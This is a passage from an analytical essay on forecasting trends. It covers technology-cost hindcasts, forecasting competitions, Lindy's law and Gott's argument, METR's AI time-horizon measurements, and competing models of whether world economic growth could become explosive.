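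Pooling the technologies let them estimate how far forecasts of this type usually miss, which they couldn't do from a single series. With data up to 2013, they forecast that solar panels would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, with roughly a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The 10% comes from solar panels alone, but the forecast errors for the other technologies give a reason to trust the 5%.

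Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues (2021) later compared similar methods with expert judgement in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. They checked older forecasts for six energy technologies against 2019 costs. The statistical forecasts were better overall than the experts' forecasts, but both mostly underestimated progress.

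### Competitions between forecasters

Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has run several competitions in which the organisers hold back the last part of each data series and ask people to forecast it. The first, published in 1982, used 1,001 series, mostly on business and the economy. The third used 3,003 and the fourth, in 2018, used 100,000.

In the early forecasting competitions, complicated statistical methods were no more accurate on average than simple ones, such as exponential smoothing, which gives recent values the most weight. Averages of several methods usually beat most individual methods. The winner in 2018 combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. Entries that relied on machine learning alone did worse than a simple average of three smoothing methods.

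Machine learning did much better in the fifth competition, in 2020, which used Walmart's daily sales. The winning programs were trained on tens of thousands of related series at once. In the sixth, which used share and fund prices from 2022 and 2023, most teams failed to beat a benchmark that treated every asset as equally likely to do well. More sophisticated methods seem to help most when there are many similar series to learn from.

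One of the more reliable simple methods damps the trend, which means it assumes that growth will slow. If sales rose by 100 units this year, it might forecast a rise of 90 next year and 81 the year after. It does well because recent trends projected at full strength tend to overshoot. This is mild evidence against extending a curve that gets steeper, but the forecasting competitions tested only short horizons, at most six years for the yearly series in 2018. They also mainly compared extrapolation methods with one another, so they provide little evidence on whether causal models would have done better.

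Short-term extrapolation also did well in the pandemic. *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data* reports purely statistical forecasts of total deaths one week ahead. From August to December 2020, the average of these forecasts had the lowest median error of the 30 models in the main comparison. But in the same period, most models gave ranges that contained the outcome less often than they should have.

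Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983) tested economists' causal models, which explained exchange rates by money supplies, incomes, interest rates and similar causes. Meese and Rogoff used the models to forecast the dollar's value against the pound, the German mark, the yen and a basket of currencies, up to a year ahead. They gave the models the actual later values of the causes, which no real forecaster would have. The models still did no better than assuming that the exchange rate would stay where it was.

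Later economists have found models that, in some periods or over several years, beat the assumption that exchange rates won't change, but few of these successes have held up for other currencies and dates. The assumption's strong record is a reason to be wary of forecasts based on weak mechanisms. It doesn't support extrapolating trends, because assuming no change means assuming that a trend won't continue.

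### How a correct model can lose

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry explain in *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998) and later work how a simple rule can beat even a correct causal model after a structural break, which is a lasting change in the process behind a series.

Suppose inflation averages 2%, and whenever something disturbs it, it moves halfway back to the average within a year. If inflation jumps to 4%, an economist who has discovered this pattern correctly forecasts 3% for next year. A rival who always expects next year's inflation to match this year's wrongly forecasts 4%.

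Now the average rises to 6%, perhaps because the central bank has changed its policy, and the economist doesn't notice. The model is still right about how quickly inflation moves, but it has the wrong destination. Starting from 2%, the next four years look like this:

| Year after the break | Actual inflation | Model | Same as last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
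| 3 | 5.5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5.75% | 3.75% | 5.5% |

The model is wrong by two percentage points every year because it keeps forecasting that inflation will fall back towards 2%. The simple rule's error halves each year. A model with the right causes can therefore forecast worse than a rule with no causes if the break changes something the model treats as fixed.

However, the simple rule did not foresee the break, and in the first year it was as wrong as the model. Before the break, both forecasters would have predicted 2% inflation four years ahead and been wrong by 3.75 points. The rule does better only because its user makes a new forecast every year with new data.

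The economist can get the same advantage and keep the mechanism by adding the model's latest error to its next forecast, which Clements and Hendry call an intercept correction. In the second year, this raises the model's forecast from 3% to the correct 5%. But if a one-off shock had caused the error, the correction would have made the next forecast worse.

### How world growth differs

The table compares the settings in which researchers have tested simple forecasts with the forecast of a new growth mode.

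| Forecasts | Number of series | How far ahead | When errors appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology costs, Farmer and Lafond | 53 | 1 to 20 years | Every year |
| Makridakis competition of 2018, yearly data | 23,000 | 1 to 6 years | Every year |
| Exchange rates, Meese and Rogoff | 4 | 1 to 12 months | Every month |
| A new growth mode | 1 | Decades or more | Perhaps once in centuries |

Having many series matters most when a forecast gives probabilities. Farmer and Lafond had data on dozens of technologies, so they could check how often costs fell outside a given range. The same check isn't possible for a shift from industry to a faster mode of growth, because there is only one world economy and no single country has made that shift yet.

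The horizon of Hanson's forecast, like that of von Foerster's, is short compared with the record when measured in years, but not when measured in doublings. World output has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, and at Hanson's projected rate of one doubling every two weeks, it would double that many times again in 31 weeks. The technology hindcasts also went far beyond their data, from six years to twenty, but they assumed that costs would keep falling at the same rate, whereas Hanson forecasts that the growth rate itself will rise more than a hundredfold.

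Feedback is also slow. Someone who forecasts the exchange rate every month gets 120 results in ten years and can drop a method that fails. The four low results from Roodman's model since 1990 concern growth within the present era, and no forecast of the next growth mode has been tested yet.

The evidence from these other fields supports forecasting that world output will keep growing at about its recent rate for the next few years. It also suggests giving a wider range than a fitted model implies, and widening it quickly as the forecast extends further ahead, since even the technology forecasts had squared errors about twice as large as the simple theory predicted. It does not test forecasts that a trend will suddenly steepen. Some of the hindcast errors came from breaks in trend, but the method was not designed to predict those breaks.

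Adapting a forecast after a break would work less well for world output than for inflation if growth changed as much as Hanson expects. Most large countries publish output figures every three months. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would double about six times between one release and the next.

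## How long an unexplained trend can be expected to last

Someone who doesn't know what drives a trend usually still knows how old it is. Two related rules use age alone to estimate how much longer the trend will last.

### Gott's argument and Lindy's law

In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He couldn't predict the politics that would bring it down, but he had no reason to think he had arrived at a special moment in its history. He therefore gave himself a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life. If a quarter of its life was over, it would last another 24 years, and if three-quarters was over, it would last another 2.7 years. So the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later.

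Gott published the argument in 1993 as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. The Copernican principle is the assumption that an observer does not occupy a special position. Gott's 95% confidence range for how much longer something will last runs from 1/39 of its current age to 39 times that age. For the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old in 1969, that meant another 11 weeks to 312 years.

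Lindy's law, a looser version of the same idea, holds that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. People usually apply it to things that don't wear out with age, such as books and ideas.

Both rules lead to the same formula. Suppose a trend is t years old, and the share of its life that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend will end within s more years only if that share is greater than t/(t + s), which has a probability of 1 − t/(t + s).

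A Pareto distribution makes this more general. It sets the chance that a trend lasts longer than x years at (m/x)^α, where m is a minimum length and α measures how quickly long lives become rare. To find the chance that a trend of age t survives s more years, we divide the chance of lasting t + s years by the chance of lasting t years. The minimum m cancels out, which leaves:

chance of ending within s more years = 1 − (t/(t + s))^α

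Gott's rule is the case where α is 1. The formula also follows from assuming that a trend has a constant but unknown risk of ending. Each year the trend survives makes a high risk less plausible. α is 1 if every level of risk seemed equally plausible at the start, and larger if high risks seemed more plausible. Much like k in Carnap's formula, α reflects what the forecaster assumed in advance, and a single trend that has not yet ended can't show which value is right.

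### Alexander's default

The blogger Scott Alexander used Lindy's law in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay about artificial intelligence. He was answering people who dismiss forecasts of rapid AI progress by saying that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. Alexander agreed that they do, but pointed out that this gives no reason to expect the change now. For example, forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it kept growing. He chose his examples because the forecasts failed, so they show that people can predict a levelling-off too early, but not how often they do.

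Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can estimate when cases will slow. For a process that nobody understands, he proposes Lindy's law as the default. He imagines two geysers, with signs saying that the first last erupted 100,000 years ago and the second ten minutes ago. Most people would expect only the second to erupt within the hour. With α at 1, Lindy's law gives the second an 86% chance of doing so and the first a chance of about one in 900 million.

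Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it would end within the next two years was therefore 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

The essay describes Lindy's law in two ways that don't agree. In one place a process continues "on average" for about as long as it already has, and in another that figure is the median. When α is 1, the median remaining life is indeed seven years, because 7/(7 + 7) is one half. But the mean is infinite. For any α above 1, the mean remaining life is:

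mean = t / (α − 1)

The mean remaining life grows without limit as α falls towards 1, because very long lives stay likely enough to dominate the average. At α = 1, the mean is 19 years if we count every remaining life over 100 years as exactly 100. With a cutoff of 1,000 years it is 35, and it keeps rising as the cutoff does. Without a cutoff, the mean is seven years only when α is 2.

| For a trend seven years old | α = 1 | α = 2 |
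|---|---|---|
| Median remaining life | 7 years | 2.9 years |
| Mean remaining life | infinite | 7 years |
| Chance of ending within 2 years | 22% | 40% |
| Chance of lasting more than 20 years | 26% | 7% |

The 22% matches the median version of the rule, while taking "on average" literally would give 40%. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI, so it is best to treat the 22% as an illustration.

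### When did the trend start?

The answer also depends on the starting date, which Alexander calls somewhat arbitrary. The table gives the chance, as of 2026, that the trend would end within two years.

| Start of the trend | Age | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, first AI workshop | 70 | 3% | 5% |
| 2012, breakthrough in image recognition | 14 | 13% | 23% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 | 18% | 33% |
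| 2019, his date for the scaling era | 7 | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, start of a faster pace | 2 | 50% | 75% |

The last row comes from the blog post *METR Time Horizons*, which reports that one measure of AI ability has doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, compared with every seven months before that.

These rows describe the ends of different patterns. AI could keep improving for decades after it stops improving at the pace of the past two years. Before using the rule, a forecaster has to decide which pattern she expects to continue, and the ages of the patterns don't help her choose.

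### Years and doublings

The choice of unit causes a similar problem for world output. Between 1700 and 2019, according to Roodman's figures, output doubled about 7.5 times. Industrial growth was then either 319 years old or 7.5 doublings old. If we set α at 1 and convert future doublings into years at the recent pace of 19 years each, the two ages lead to different forecasts:

| Start of industrial growth | Age in 2019 | Median further life, counting years | Median further life, counting doublings | Chance of ending by 2100, counting years | Chance of ending by 2100, counting doublings |
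|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 319 years, 7.5 doublings | 319 years | 143 years | 20% | 36% |
| 1820 | 199 years, 6.6 doublings | 199 years | 126 years | 29% | 39% |
| 1950 | 69 years, 3.8 doublings | 69 years | 72 years | 54% | 53% |

The two counts give nearly the same result for growth since 1950, because output has doubled at a fairly steady pace since then. They differ for the longer periods because the early doublings were much slower.

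Which unit is better depends on what will end the trend, so using the rule requires some idea of the cause. If industrial growth will end when the economy reaches a certain size, as Hanson suggests, doublings are the natural unit. If it will end because of a war or a political change that could come in any year, years make more sense.

### Objections about sampling

Gott's argument requires the observer to arrive at a random moment. Gott warned against using the rule at a wedding, where the guests have come because the marriage is beginning. One minute after the vows, the rule gives a 97.5% chance that the marriage will be over within 39 minutes. Forecasters don't arrive at random either, because they tend to write about a trend once it has become spectacular, which could easily be late in its course.

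The Pareto version uses only the fact that the trend has survived for t years, so it doesn't require the forecaster to have observed the trend at a random point in its life. However, the forecaster then needs a reason to think that the lengths of trends follow a Pareto distribution.

The estimate also depends on whether the observer is treated as living at a random moment in the era or as a random person from it. Take someone in 1700 who knew that farming had been dominant since about 4856 BCE, Hanson's date. If 1700 was a random moment in the farming era, the chance that the era would end within the next 120 years was 120/6,675, or 1.8%. But population was growing. If it doubled every 909 years, as output did in Hanson's model, about half of the people who had lived in the era up to any given date had lived in the 909 years before that date. For a random person, the chance is therefore 1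 − 2^(−120/909), or about 9%, nearly five times as high. The farming era did end in roughly that period, but one case isn't enough to tell which estimate was better calibrated.

### Objections about kinds and limits

Gott's rule gives a dog of any age an even chance of living to twice that age. In 2000 the physicist Carlton Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old that the dog would not live to twice its age, but Gott declined.

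The rule is meant only for cases where we know nothing about typical lifespans, which excludes dogs. But such complete ignorance is rare, and even then the rule assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the risk of ending falls with age. At any moment the risk is α/t per year, where t is the trend's age in years. With α at 1, that is 14% a year for a trend seven years old and 7% for one fourteen years old. A dog's risk of dying rises with age, while a radioactive atom's risk of decaying never changes. The risk also tends to rise for a trend that is using up a limited supply, such as an epidemic that is running out of people who have not yet caught the disease.

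A forecaster could use records of many technologies, such as Farmer and Lafond's, to count how often trends of each age broke, and so measure the risk of a break instead of assuming it. She would still have to decide whether AI progress or world output belongs in the same class as the cost of solar panels. Norton raises the same question about bismuth and wax.

These estimates can also conflict with known limits to growth. If industrial growth began in 1820 and α is 1, it has a 10% chance of lasting another 1,791 years. At the present pace, output would double 94 more times in that time and become more than 10^28 times as large. A 10% chance of that much growth is very hard to believe.

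Limits mainly affect the far future, though. Suppose AI progress can't last more than another ten years because chips and electricity will run out. Trends that would have lasted longer end at ten years, so the mean remaining life falls from infinity to 6.2 years, but the chance of an end within two years is still 22%. A sudden limit therefore removes the rule's most absurd result, the infinite mean, without ruling out its use for short-range forecasts. If shortages build up gradually, the risk starts to rise much earlier.

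### The METR series

AI progress recently gave forecasters a quick test of how long a trend lasts. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time. This length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has each model attempt every task several times, and fits a curve:

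log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds of success are zero. If a is 6, b is 1 and lengths are in minutes, the horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. The same model would succeed 73% of the time on 32-minute tasks and 27% of the time on 128-minute tasks.

According to a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the time horizon of leading models rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. That is about ten and a half doublings in six years, or one every seven months, which matches the doubling time METR got by fitting an exponential to all the leading models. METR saw no sign of a slowdown and rejected a logistic curve, noting that when all the data come from the left side of such a curve, small differences in the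 data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

The early data included only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, which mattered most in 2025, according to *How to game the METR plot*. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the total number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

### A turning point in June 2025?

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth in AI capabilities had already begun to level off. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's scores for 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point, after which each year adds less than the one before, fell on 6 June 2025. By their measure, the logistic curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

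This comparison favours the logistic curve. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise squared errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fitted their logarithms. In the first fit, a curve that overestimates GPT-2's horizon a hundredfold is wrong by only about three minutes, so the last few models almost entirely determine the result. The hyperbola fitted to world output in dollars had the same weakness.

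The paper tests its models only on the data used to fit them, and describes continued exponential growth as plausible. It also proposes a mechanism in which overall ability is the product of two parts, the basic language model and its training in step-by-step reasoning. Each follows its own logistic curve, with inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Under this mechanism, progress would plateau unless there were another breakthrough. That forecast stayed close to METR's until about July 2026.

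The simple logistic curve failed almost at once. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, and the best horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours, so the ceiling was roughly four hours or less. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours in December 2025, but that model was not among the 15. Claude Opus 4.6 was released on the day the paper appeared. METR estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, then at about 12 after correcting an error in its analysis.

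Opus 4.6's score counted against METR's original exponential as well as against the logistic curve, although the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) concluded that the new models showed the exponential to be "alive and well". Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, METR's original trend of doubling every seven months gives about 2.7 hours a year later, and Opus 4.6 scored more than four times that. The score was closer to the faster trend since 2024, but doubling every 4.3 months still gives only about 5.8 hours.

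The score itself is uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that errors in the human times may justify cutting the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the right cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Even a 60% cut would leave Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours, above the logistic ceiling. Other evidence suggests that it could do long tasks. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once and four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

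*Position*, a later version of the Wharton paper for a machine-learning conference, still maintains that the inflection point has passed.

### Four curves that fit equally well

Rejecting one logistic curve did not show which curve was right. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* refits METR's results with four shapes for the growth of ability over time. The first corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, the next two allow it to accelerate, and the last has a ceiling. All four fit about equally well, but they lead to very different forecasts of when models will complete longer tasks half the time:

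| Shape | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic, accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The analysis also included a curve that, like Roodman's, reaches infinity on a definite date. The data hardly changed the date the analyst had assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about it.

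In a comment on this analysis, one of METR's researchers objected that it used only recent models and that data going back to 2019 would favour an exponential or a slightly accelerating curve. Adding the older models changed the results little. A single smooth curve also fits the full record poorly, because growth sped up visibly around 2024.

The unit of measurement also matters. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI. They found that between two minutes and half an hour, longer tasks are hardly any harder. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but part of that growth may reflect a stretch of easy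 gains, and the same doubling time doesn't always mean the same amount of progress.

Errors in the human completion times seem to affect the growth rate less than the horizons, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for people who failed a task and for tasks nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

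### Results from late 2026

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, which also counts against the Wharton paper's two-part forecast. The models did worse at work that requires judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new tests of AI systems and found none of the designs useful.

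The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids some of these measurement problems by merging many tests into one score. Progress on the index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*, so the faster pace was not confined to METR's coding tasks. But an ECI point doesn't correspond to any quantity outside the index, such as hours of human work, so a straight line on the index could represent exponential growth in some abilities and much slower growth in others.

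High scores also didn't guarantee good performance in a job. Epoch tested six models on its own office work, including the two with the highest ECI scores, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger version of this objection. Extending METR's series to September 2026 with ECI scores gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours for tasks they complete 80% of the time. Naam compares this with data from inside OpenAI and Google, which imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratio is more than a hundred, but the comparison is not a clean test, because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement and the companies' tasks are a different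 mix. It still suggests that a trend in tasks a computer can grade may not apply to ordinary work.

There was also evidence that the trend was ending because progress had sped up. METR estimated in November that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, as summarised in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. But according to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a jump with one new model followed by a smaller rise in the pace fits the same few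 data points quite well.

Alexander defines the end of a trend as a change in its shape, so a lasting acceleration would end it just as a plateau would. Lindy's law gives the probability that the trend will change, but not the direction of the change.

### Six more months of growth

The results after February 2026 were enough to reject a ceiling of four hours, but not a higher one. Suppose horizons follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of one working month, or about 167 hours. When the horizon reaches 12 hours, the exponential that matched this curve at the start is at 12.9 hours. That 7% gap is far smaller than the 30% error METR considers plausible. Scores in 2026 could therefore look exponential whether growth would continue for years or slow within a few more doublings.

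A forecast based on a trend's age changes little when the trend continues for a few more months. If the trend that Alexander dated from 2019 survived from May to November 2026, its age rose from seven years to 7.5. With α at 1, that lowered its chance of ending within the next two years from 22% to 21%.

The trend's survival also hardly helps to choose between values of α. Its chance of surviving those six months was 93% with an α of 1 and 87% with an α of 2. Both values made survival likely, so the outcome favours an α of 1 by odds of only about 1.07 to 1. To learn much more from the trend's survival, forecasters would have to wait for a further large fraction of its current age, which means several years for AI and a century or more for industrial growth.

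## How much weight a pattern should get

A forecaster who takes the long acceleration seriously still has to decide how heavily to weigh it against other evidence, such as a shorter but better-measured record or a detailed study of today's economy.

### Inside and outside views

A forecaster can take the inside view, based on the details of a case, or the outside view, based on how similar cases turned out. The distinction goes back to work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. Kahneman had learned the difference on a team writing a school course on decision-making. Its members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. A colleague then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

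A plan includes only the steps the planner can foresee, and the planner usually assumes that each will go well. If a project has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 do is only 36%. Records of past projects include delays, even ones that no planner would have thought of.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested combining the two views:

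forecast = average of similar cases + r × (plan − average of similar cases)

Here r is the correlation between past plans and their outcomes. Suppose a city's schools take 30 months to build on average, and the plan for a new one allows 18. If r is 0.5, the forecast is 24 months. If past plans were unrelated to outcomes, r would be zero and the forecast would be the average, 30 months.

The method works because the city can estimate both the average and r from its record of building many schools. People forecasting changes in growth mode have no such record, so they can't estimate r.

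Roodman calls his model of world output an outside view, and the forecast that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less an inside view. He notes that outside views have proved useful in project management and in predicting current affairs, where forecasters can check many results within a few years. He hopes the disagreement between the two views of world growth will make forecasters re-examine their assumptions, but he doesn't argue that the outside view should overrule the inside one. He concludes that the usual forecast underestimates how unstable growth can be.

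### Which past counts?

To take the outside view, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that she treats as similar. An insurer has this problem with a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons, because smokers and marathon runners have different life expectancies. The insurer may be able to find data on smokers who run, but a forecaster of world growth has only one world's history and must choose how much of it to use.

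The table uses Roodman's figures and assumes that the average growth of each period continues from 2019 to 2100.

| Period | Average growth per year | Output in 2100, relative to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 15 times |
| 1820–2019 | 2.3% | 6.5 times |
| 10,000 BCE–2019 | 0.09% | 1.07 times |

All three forecasts are outside views because they use only past growth, but the forecaster still has to choose what to extend. Extending the average growth rate of the last twelve thousand years gives near-stagnation, while extending the rise in the growth rate over the same period gives Roodman's explosion. The last two centuries are ambiguous in the same way. Growth averaged 0.8% a year from 1820 to 1870 and 3.4% from 1973 to 2019. If it keeps rising at that pace, it will reach nearly 9% by 2100, and output will be more than 100 times its 2019 level.

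In his 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson suggests relying more on recent data for the near future and more on the long record for distant dates. This is sensible if the records differ only in length. But most of the long record comes from a time when extra output led to a larger population, and its length doesn't make up for that.

Forecasters who extend the same acceleration can disagree about its timing. Davidson built a version of Roodman's model that keeps the acceleration but changes the starting growth rate. It uses the actual average of about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades instead of the 7% that Roodman's equation implies. This change delays the predicted explosive growth by about 40 years, and Davidson gives this version more weight than the original as an outside view.

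### Conventional forecasts for the next century

Economists who estimate the future costs of climate change need growth forecasts for a century or more ahead, which they usually base on data since 1900. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) fits a model to income per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. In the model, each country's income tends to return, often very slowly, to a position relative to a shared global path, and the growth rate of that path can also drift.

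The model's central forecast is that world income per person will grow by 2.0% a year over the next 100 years, with a 67% interval from 1.1% to 3.0%. Income per person would end up at about three times today's level at the bottom of that range and about 19 times at the top. The model still gives a one in three chance of a result outside that range.

The record behind this forecast is shorter than it looks. At most 52 of the countries have data for any year before 1950. Müller and colleagues also filter out fluctuations that last less than about 15 years, which reduces 118 annual figures for a country to 17 numbers.

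The answer depends substantially on an assumption about how much the growth rate of the global path can drift. The data contain so little information about this drift that the final estimate of it hardly differs from the one Müller and colleagues assumed at the start. The interval narrowed to between 1.5% and 2.9% when they assumed half as much drift, and widened to between 0.7% and 3.1% when they assumed 50% more.

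They also backtested the model by using data up to 1977 to forecast where each country would stand relative to the global path 20 years later. If the model were well calibrated, 25% of countries would have ended up in the lowest quarter of their forecast ranges, but 57% did. Forecasts from 1987 did much better. With 113 countries, the test provides useful evidence about differences between countries, but much less about the global path, for which there were only six overlapping forecasts.

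*Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a statistical method with a survey of experts. The experts' average forecast was growth of 2.1% a year per person up to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Every expert gave at least a 90% chance that average growth would stay below 5%. The paper concludes that economists have been underestimating the uncertainty, and therefore the chance of extreme climate change.

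The survey is weaker evidence against explosive growth than these numbers suggest. According to Coefficient Giving's report, the experts saw growth data for 1900 to 2000 before they answered, but nothing about the longer acceleration or what might cause another. Nobody asked them directly about explosive growth, and on average they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

These conventional forecasts are extrapolations too. The model for 113 countries describes how growth rates have changed but not why. Other models used for projections to 2100 include workers and machines, but Davidson found that most assume technology will advance at a constant rate. Conventional forecasts do have better data than Roodman's model and can be checked more often. But the years since 1900 include no change like the industrial revolution, so a model fitted to them has no example from which to estimate the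 chance of another.

### Explosion, steady growth or ignorance

Davidson sorts forecasts for this century into three "stories". In the explosive growth story, world output grows by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, fast enough to double in 2.6 years. In the standard story, income per person in the richest countries keeps growing at about 2% a year, although he also includes forecasts of a slowdown or a rise to about 4%. In the ignorance story, growth has risen greatly before and nobody understands why, so nobody should rule out another rise.

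The best argument for explosive growth comes from economic models, not ancient population figures. Davidson took models that economists had built to explain steady modern growth and changed one assumption, so that machines could replace workers much more easily. The models then typically produced explosive growth. At present, extra laptops are of little use once everyone has one. If software could also do the user's work, each extra machine could keep adding to output.

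Davidson acknowledges that two reviewers gave explosive growth much lower probabilities than he did. One of them argued that growth depends more on the essential things an economy does badly than on the things it does well. Davidson illustrates this with a worker who makes cheese sandwiches, spending ten minutes each on making the bread, making the cheese and putting them together. If machines make the bread and cheese instantly, the worker can produce three times as many sandwiches, but improving those machines further won't increase output. This may be why farming and computing have improved so much without making the whole economy grow faster. Davidson replies that full automation would leave no such bottleneck, so he and the reviewer disagree mainly about whether machines could take over every essential task, and how quickly output could then grow.

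The same reviewer objected to reasoning from ratios. If growth rose from 0.3% to 3%, it increased tenfold, and another tenfold increase would give 30%. But if early growth was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and repeating it would give 300%. Growth rose by about three percentage points in either case, and adding another three gives only 6%. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 who had seen growth rise from 0.03% to 0.3% could have used this argument to dismiss growth of 3%, which later happened. His example shows that adding percentage points would have failed once, but multiplying is still unreliable because the result depends on an early growth rate that nobody knows well.

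The standard story has the best data, a possible explanation for why growth stopped accelerating (the fall in fertility), and some direct evidence. Nordhaus looked for early signs of an explosion in US data up to 2014, such as faster productivity growth and a larger share of income going to the owners of capital. Five of his seven tests showed no movement towards an explosion, and the other two showed movement so slow that an explosion would not come until about 2100. Davidson lowered his probability of an explosion before 2040 because of these results, but hardly changed it for the second half of the century.

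Theory supports steady growth less well than the long record of it suggests. In Roodman's equation, growth is constant only if B is exactly zero, and most theories that try to explain technological progress need a similar coincidence. Both Roodman and Davidson therefore doubt that steady growth is the natural state of an economy. But growth can look steady for a long time if B is merely close to zero. If B is 0.01, an economy growing at 3% today will still be growing at less than 3.1% in 80 years. The argument is therefore weak against steady growth until 2100, even though it is strong against steady growth for ever. Davidson has a better reason to expect a change, because his preferred models predict that growth will slow as population levels off.

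The ignorance story needs the fewest assumptions. Ruling out an explosion requires rejecting every theory that makes one plausible, which is hard without understanding growth. But it is equally hard to rule out a collapse, and someone who doesn't know what drives growth can't tell whether the chance of another acceleration is 1% or 40%.

The arguments only loosely determine the probability of explosive growth, as Davidson's own figures show. His conclusion puts the probability by 2100 at more than 10%, combining a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of over a third that it then causes an explosion. An appendix puts it at about 30%. The two figures are consistent, since the first is a minimum, but they differ by a factor of three. Reviewers of another Davidson report, on when AI might match human abilities, complained that its numbers were too precise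 and recommended using more than one set of probabilities, which would suit growth forecasts too.

### Mixing two models

A forecaster who can't choose between models can give each a weight and average their probabilities. Suppose she gives 10% to an explosive model like Roodman's, with a 50% chance of explosion by 2047, and 90% to a conventional model with almost no chance of one:

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0% = 5%

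Her forecast is proportional to the weight she gives the explosive model. A 2% weight would make the forecast 1%, and a 30% weight would make it 15%. She still has to choose the weight, but the mixture separates her trust in the model from what the model implies.

New data should change the weights. Suppose world output grows at about 3% a year for the next decade. The conventional model gave such a decade a 40% chance, and the explosive model, which expected much faster growth, gave it 10%. These likelihoods are only illustrative. To update, she multiplies each weight by the chance that the model gave to what happened, and divides by the total:

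new weight = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 2.7%

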